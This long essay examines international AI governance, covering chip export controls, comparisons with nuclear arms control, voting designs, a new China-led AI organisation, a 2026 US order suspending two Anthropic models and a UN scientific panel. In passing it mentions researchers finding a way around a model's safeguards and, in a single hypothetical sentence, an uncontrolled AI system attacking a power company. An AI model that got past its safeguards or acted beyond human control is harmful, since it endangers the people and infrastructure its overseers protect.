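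Buyers, as well as suppliers, could apply pressure. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, open their markets only to companies that test models before release and accept independent audits. China and the EU have used their markets in much the same way against unapproved American crops. The threat of exclusion works on a company that wants to sell its model abroad, but it would do little to stop one that trained a model for its own research or for its government's armed forces. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* gives middle powers a smaller role, arguing that they cannot enforce a pause in AI development but can draft standards that rivals would not propose themselves.

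### Chips, uranium and germs

Most of these penalties depend on chips, which people often compare to uranium. Chips may give suppliers even more leverage than uranium does. MIRI points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that TSMC uses. Small hidden stocks of chips are also of little use for training. MIRI estimates in its draft treaty that 16 H100 chips need about a week for 10²² operations, so they would need nearly two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

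The comparison has limits. Chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. The computation needed for a given AI ability has been falling by two thirds every year, unlike the amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb. The nuclear suppliers' cartel included both superpowers, whereas the United States and its allies control the chokepoints in the chip supply chain. China is mainly a target of that control, which gives it a strong reason to build its own chips.

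Taiwan complicates matters further, because China claims the island where most of the chips are made. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Scher and colleagues would copy the nuclear arrangement, under which international inspectors visit Taiwan's reactors even though Taiwan does not belong to the treaty.

Like a microbe and unlike uranium, a trained AI model can be copied. Anyone with the weights can do it in seconds, and no supplier can take the copies back. Scher and colleagues accept this. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and had released the weights of many. The draft treaty would ban large modifications to those models but not their use. Someone who stole a large model would still need many chips to serve it to millions of users, but a small group that needed only a few answers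 could manage with very few.

In *Regulating AI Development*, the physicist Steven Koonin (2026) ranks nuclear weapons, biological weapons and AI by how easily outsiders can detect them, and he thinks AI is the hardest to police. Enrichment plants are large and need special materials. A biological weapons programme may leave traces such as orders for suspicious DNA, animal trials or a campaign to vaccinate the country's own people. He argues that AI training leaves no comparable signs because a rented data centre that trains a model looks from outside like one that forecasts the weather.

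Koonin also doubts that states would keep an agreement, because closed societies could cheat in private while open ones complied visibly, so the rules would mainly restrain the wrong side. Governments that limited AI would also be asking citizens to give up better cancer tests and higher farm yields, which is much harder to sustain than giving up bombs.

Koonin is right about outside appearances, but that is a reason to let inspectors into the building. Very large data centres are comparatively easy to find because they draw so much power. In a study that Hatz reviews, Baker compared AI with nuclear arms control and concluded that verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if governments focused on chips and developed the methods early enough. Koonin notes that his Hoover Institution colleague Niall Ferguson draws the opposite lesson from nuclear history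 and favours US–China arms control for AI.

Great powers might not let inspectors examine their AI systems, even though Americans and Russians inspected each other's missile sites hundreds of times in the 1990s. Inspectors can count missiles without making them less useful, but Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a cyber weapon loses most of its value once a rival has seen it. Inspecting the code and data of a military AI system might do the same kind of damage. This is a reason to prefer methods that measure how much computing a site does without revealing its purpose, though such methods can miss small but dangerous models.

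Hatz defends the nuclear comparison even where the technologies differ, because it supplies useful concepts, shows what will not work and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. These benefits justify studying nuclear history but not copying its institutions. The review included only works that drew lessons from nuclear history, so its sample probably overrepresents people who find the comparison useful.

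### The case for equal votes

Most of these designs give the majority of countries little say. MacAskill admits that his founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any real international control over AGI.

The case for giving countries an equal say is that those that build little AI may still bear much of its risk. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) argues that African and other southern countries mostly use models built elsewhere, but may suffer disproportionately from fraud, cyberattacks, lost jobs and automated decisions based on foreign data. If votes were allotted by computing power or investment, these countries would have almost none. Countries have already complained of being left out. According to Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la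 IA*, governments that join the Global Partnership on AI must endorse principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, even if they had no say in writing them. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* criticizes the United States for making its AI rules with "no treaty, no charter, and no vote".

There is also a practical argument for giving more countries a vote. Trade penalties work only if many countries apply them, and a government has less reason to give up cheap AI services to uphold rules it had no vote on. Ugandan farmers contributed more under a monitor they had elected, which is modest evidence that having a vote matters.

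If each country has one vote, a country without AI companies can vote for strict limits that wouldn't burden it, or for access to models that their developers consider too dangerous to share. The United States could respond by staying out, as it did with the Seabed Authority. One vote per country also represents people unequally, because countries differ so much in population.

One compromise would keep MacAskill's weighted votes but apply the second condition for major decisions to all member states instead of the nine founders. The United States would keep its majority on ordinary matters and its veto on major ones, and poorer countries could together block the release of a model they feared. But if 150 countries joined and two thirds had to agree, 51 could also block a penalty. The wider condition would therefore suit decisions to release a model much better than decisions to punish a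 violator.

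## How states have begun to enforce and organise AI rules

Governments have already created an AI organisation in which every country has one vote, but it has no power to punish anybody. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

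More countries signed over the summer, and 38 had signed by November. SESEC, a European office that follows technical standards in China, lists 37 of them in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Sixteen are in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The list includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran, but not the United States, India or any EU country.

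### One vote each in Shanghai

A Council of all the members takes decisions under the agreement, according to an article-by-article analysis by the international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras. Two thirds of the members must be present. The Council first tries to reach consensus, and if it can't, a decision needs the votes of two thirds of the members present and voting.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum votes | Votes needed if everyone votes |
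|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras says 13 votes would be enough with 29 members, but 13 is slightly less than two thirds of 20. He also worries that one country could decide alone in a three-member organisation. That could happen only if the other country present abstained and the rules did not count its abstention as a vote. In a larger Council, if 26 of the 38 members attended and 11 of them abstained, ten votes would carry a decision.

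China has no veto. All 38 members have equal votes, so China's Shapley–Shubik index, a measure of voting power, is one in 38, or 2.6 percent, compared with 19.6 percent in the Security Council. If all 38 voted, it would take 13 countries to block a decision, the same as the number of African states on SESEC's list. China would need 12 others to vote with it to block one.

This is a real concession on paper by the strongest member, but China gave up little. The agreement confines the organisation to civilian AI. Its functions are to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, to train people, and to bring national strategies and technical standards closer together. It has a Council and a Secretariat but no inspectorate, and it cannot fine members or cut off their trade. Moscow accepted majority voting in the IAEA on similar terms in 1956, after refusing it in 1946 for a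 body that could punish countries. China's consent is therefore weak evidence that it would let other countries outvote it on a penalty.

A host and founder also has influence beyond its formal vote. Members will pay yearly contributions based on the Universal Postal Union's scale, which has ten classes and an extra one for the poorest countries. The Council can adjust contributions for a country's level of development. It can also accept money from outside governments, companies and individuals, as long as this does not distort the organisation's aims. These rules do not stop a rich member from funding the programmes it prefers, as large donors do at the IAEA.

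According to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), China has promised to offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, set up cooperation centres with six regional groups, and give 30 countries the use of a weather-warning system. This is leadership in the sense that China pays for something other countries benefit from. It isn't enforcement, because no country would lose its training places for building an unsafe model. Poorer members may still hesitate to vote against China because it trains their engineers.

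Magliveras thinks the organisation could eventually issue binding principles without a new treaty, and that the UN would then find it hard to ignore them. He may be right, but a member that disliked the principles could leave on a year's notice.

The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) reports that China ratified it first, in early November. Russia accepted it by a government decree that took effect on 26 November. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* reports that the agreement itself took effect the same day, but that would require a third ratification, and none is publicly known. The Council has therefore probably never had the chance to vote.

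A commentary from Hungary's Ludovika University attributes the American absence to Washington's hostility to AI regulation, and the European absence to the EU's AI Act, which takes a different approach. The second explanation is better. The Act, adopted in 2024, already lets the European Commission fine companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The EU can therefore enforce its own rules on foreign companies and has little need for a forum in Shanghai. Like the Shanghai agreement, the Act does not cover military AI.

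The first explanation fits badly with what the US government did five weeks before the signing.

### Eighteen days without two models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI company, that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had shared Mythos 5 with only a few companies and governments because the model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. It had released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public that month. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around those safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*.

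The order covered foreigners everywhere, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made the order in what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence from now on. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* sets out the two legal grounds he gave:

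- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- The export regulations let the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Both rules were written for goods, software and technical knowledge. The department had not previously treated letting someone use a model over the internet as an export, so a court might have disagreed with it, but the question never reached court.

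Two weeks later, a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said these partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter left the controls on Fable 5, the model that most people had been using, in place. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began to restore access the next day.

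Anthropic had meanwhile added a safeguard against the method that Amazon's researchers had found. According to Lutnick's letter, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US* (2026), the company also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on the release of future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence back if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments.

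No AI agreement between governments has led to action as quickly. Here, one official wrote the rule, judged that a company's product fell under it and made the company comply, with no vote at any stage. By contrast, after the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, it took another 15 months to report the breach to the Security Council. If the tie-breaking thesis means that someone must be able to act over objections, a national government with an export law easily meets that condition.

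But the case is much closer to NIH withdrawing a grant than to the United States pressuring Iran. Anthropic is based in America and depends on American law. It had not broken an international rule, because none existed, and it had strong reasons to settle quickly. The order doesn't show that Washington could do the same to a Chinese company, let alone to the Chinese government.

It also depended on how Anthropic distributes its models. Customers send their questions to computers that the company controls, so it can cut everyone off at once. China's open-source models, however, have been downloaded more than 10 billion times, according to Xinhua, and their developers cannot recall those copies. Such an order therefore falls hardest on the companies that have kept the most control over their models, which creates an unwelcome incentive to give up that control.

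It is unclear how much the suspension improved safety. It gave Anthropic time to close one gap, but the company has said that making a model fully resistant to such tricks is "probably impossible". If officials responded to every new trick with a suspension, the most capable models would seldom be available.

The order may also have influenced other companies. Ten days before it, President Trump had created a voluntary scheme under which developers could show the government their strongest models up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group whose names it had shared with officials. It did so at the government's request, without an order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for extensive safety testing but said he did not like the government picking the customers. The episode resembles Miller's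 finding about nuclear sanctions, in that the visible penalty fell on one company while the threat may have changed the behaviour of several. With so few companies, though, it is impossible to tell whether they acted from fear of a similar order or from ordinary goodwill towards a regulator.

The first letter made no exception for allies. A hospital in London or a bank in Tokyo lost access to the models on the same day as a user in Moscow, and the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American. A government that had built services on these models would have learned that one foreign official could cut off its access, and it had no body to appeal to. In July, Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. China has its own reasons to make that argument, but the events of June gave it a new example.

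### Chips and a club of suppliers

The United States has a longer record of using chips to put pressure on another great power. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. It claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, so the restrictions also cover the factories in Taiwan that make most advanced AI chips. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan added their own limits on exports of chipmaking machines.

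Each of these governments used its own export law instead of waiting for the Wassenaar Arrangement to act, since Russia could have objected there. The United States pressed the other two to join. The result depended on a few sellers and one organiser, as it had with the nuclear suppliers in the 1970s.

The controls have slowed China but not stopped it, and the United States has not applied them consistently. On 8 December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled or tried to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. On the same day President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. Those terms make the control partly a tariff. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, which is a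 reasonable argument about trade but a different aim from keeping the chips out of China.

China can also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced wide controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and some chip-making equipment. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month, China suspended the new controls for a year. The United States in turn suspended a rule that would have extended its own restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. In Nikiforakis's experiments, people punished less when their targets could retaliate. The American suspension looks like the same behaviour between governments, although both leaders also wanted a truce on tariffs.

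In December 2025 the United States gathered several partners into Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and computing for AI. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India followed by February 2026. The declaration sets out shared aims but creates no court or voting system. The members matter because together they supply much of the memory, equipment and capital behind the world's data centres.

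American officials have reportedly pressed countries not to belong to both Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation. None of the countries just named is on SESEC's list, which could mean that the pressure worked or that most of them never wanted to join. Better evidence would be a country that was about to sign in Shanghai but decided not to after a warning, or one that joined both and suffered for it.

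Members of the American group did not gain a say in American decisions by joining. India signed in February, but its users still lost access to Fable 5 in June, along with everyone else. Snidal distinguishes between a leader that provides benefits to its followers itself and one that makes them contribute, and the United States has been doing some of both. It offers its partners a place in the supply chain, asks them to give up Chinese business, and keeps the right to act alone.

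### The General Assembly outvotes Washington

At the UN, governments have set up a scientific panel on AI over American opposition. The General Assembly set the panel's terms in resolution 79/325, adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, no more than two of whom may share a nationality, and they serve for three years in a personal capacity. They are to summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits once a year without telling governments what to do. Their mandate excludes military AI.

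The secretary-general, António Guterres, chose 40 people for the panel from more than 2,600 candidates. Their appointment required the Assembly's approval, which it gave in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the Associated Press. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 countries did not vote. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

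Each country had an equal vote, and the majority decided without a tie-breaker or the consent of the country with most of the world's AI computing power. A consensus rule would have prevented the decision. The members of the germ-weapons treaty, who need consensus, still have no science panel of their own, so the comparison favours majority voting for tasks of this kind.

Being outvoted did the United States very little harm, however. The panel cannot inspect a laboratory or demand a company's records, and two of its members are American scientists, despite Washington's vote. It is less certain that the panel will learn enough about the most advanced models, because a handful of American and Chinese companies hold much of the information it would need. A hostile government could damage the panel's work simply by advising those companies not to help.

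The same resolution created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. Magliveras is scathing about the whole UN effort and points out that nobody there is even discussing a treaty. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". This is wrong about who can currently stop a dangerous model, as the June order had just shown, but he meant it as a claim about who ought to decide. Judging by the 117 votes, many governments seem to agree with him, at least while agreeing commits them to nothing.

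### What Washington and Beijing have written down

The two countries that would matter most to any limit on advanced AI have started to talk to each other. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after a summit in September the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.)

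An incident channel lets governments contact each other quickly when something goes wrong. If an AI system that nobody controlled broke into a Chinese power company from American computers, Beijing would want to know within hours whether it was an attack. A call could prevent retaliation for an accident. But the caller could lie, and the channel gives neither side a way to check what the other says. In the terms used for nuclear rules, it can reduce misunderstanding but doesn't help with verification.

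Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not say what these were. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). These are compatible but different commitments. A guardrail might be a limit on what companies may build, while human control might mean only that an officer approves each strike.

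Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said more specifically that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

That is weaker in form than the statement of November 2024, in which President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was one sentence with no inspections behind it, but the White House published it, and another government could quote it to either leader. Nobody can do that with Bessent's version, and the two sides could later disagree in good faith about what their leaders said.

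There may be reasons to leave the understanding unwritten at this stage. A written text would have forced both sides to define "military decisions", which might have taken officials the whole summit. A spoken understanding is easier to reach and for both leaders to defend at home. But the cuts to nuclear arsenals at the end of the Cold War came with long, tedious treaties and hundreds of inspections, and Soviet and American officials argued over the wording because they expected to be bound by it.

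The talks have no chair, no vote and no third party, so either country can stop any proposal. For now that makes little difference because there are no proposals to block. If the talks ever produced a limit on training, the choice of default would matter a great deal, as it does in MIRI's draft treaty.

### How much a few months can prove

The IAEA opened in 1957 but did not make its first finding of non-compliance, against Iraq, until 1991. Its first six months revealed a dispute over seats, but not how its Board would treat a state that broke the rules. The Shanghai organisation is less than six months old and may not legally exist yet, so it is too early to tell how it would handle violations.

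So these events are better evidence about what governments will accept than about whether AI rules need a great power to enforce them, because no state has yet had to comply with an AI rule against its will. China agreed to an equal vote in a body without penalties, and the United States let itself be outvoted on a panel without powers, but each kept all decisions about its own most advanced AI to itself. This is roughly what the history of the IAEA suggests they would do, though the stakes were low in both cases, and either country might act differently if they were high.

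The order of 12 June fits the public-goods model of enforcement, since the United States acted on a danger to its own networks and could bear the burden of doing so. A more revealing case would be an American AI model that mainly endangered people elsewhere, for example by helping criminals empty bank accounts in countries that buy little from the United States. Suspending a profitable model to protect those people would take a kind of leadership that the June order did not require.
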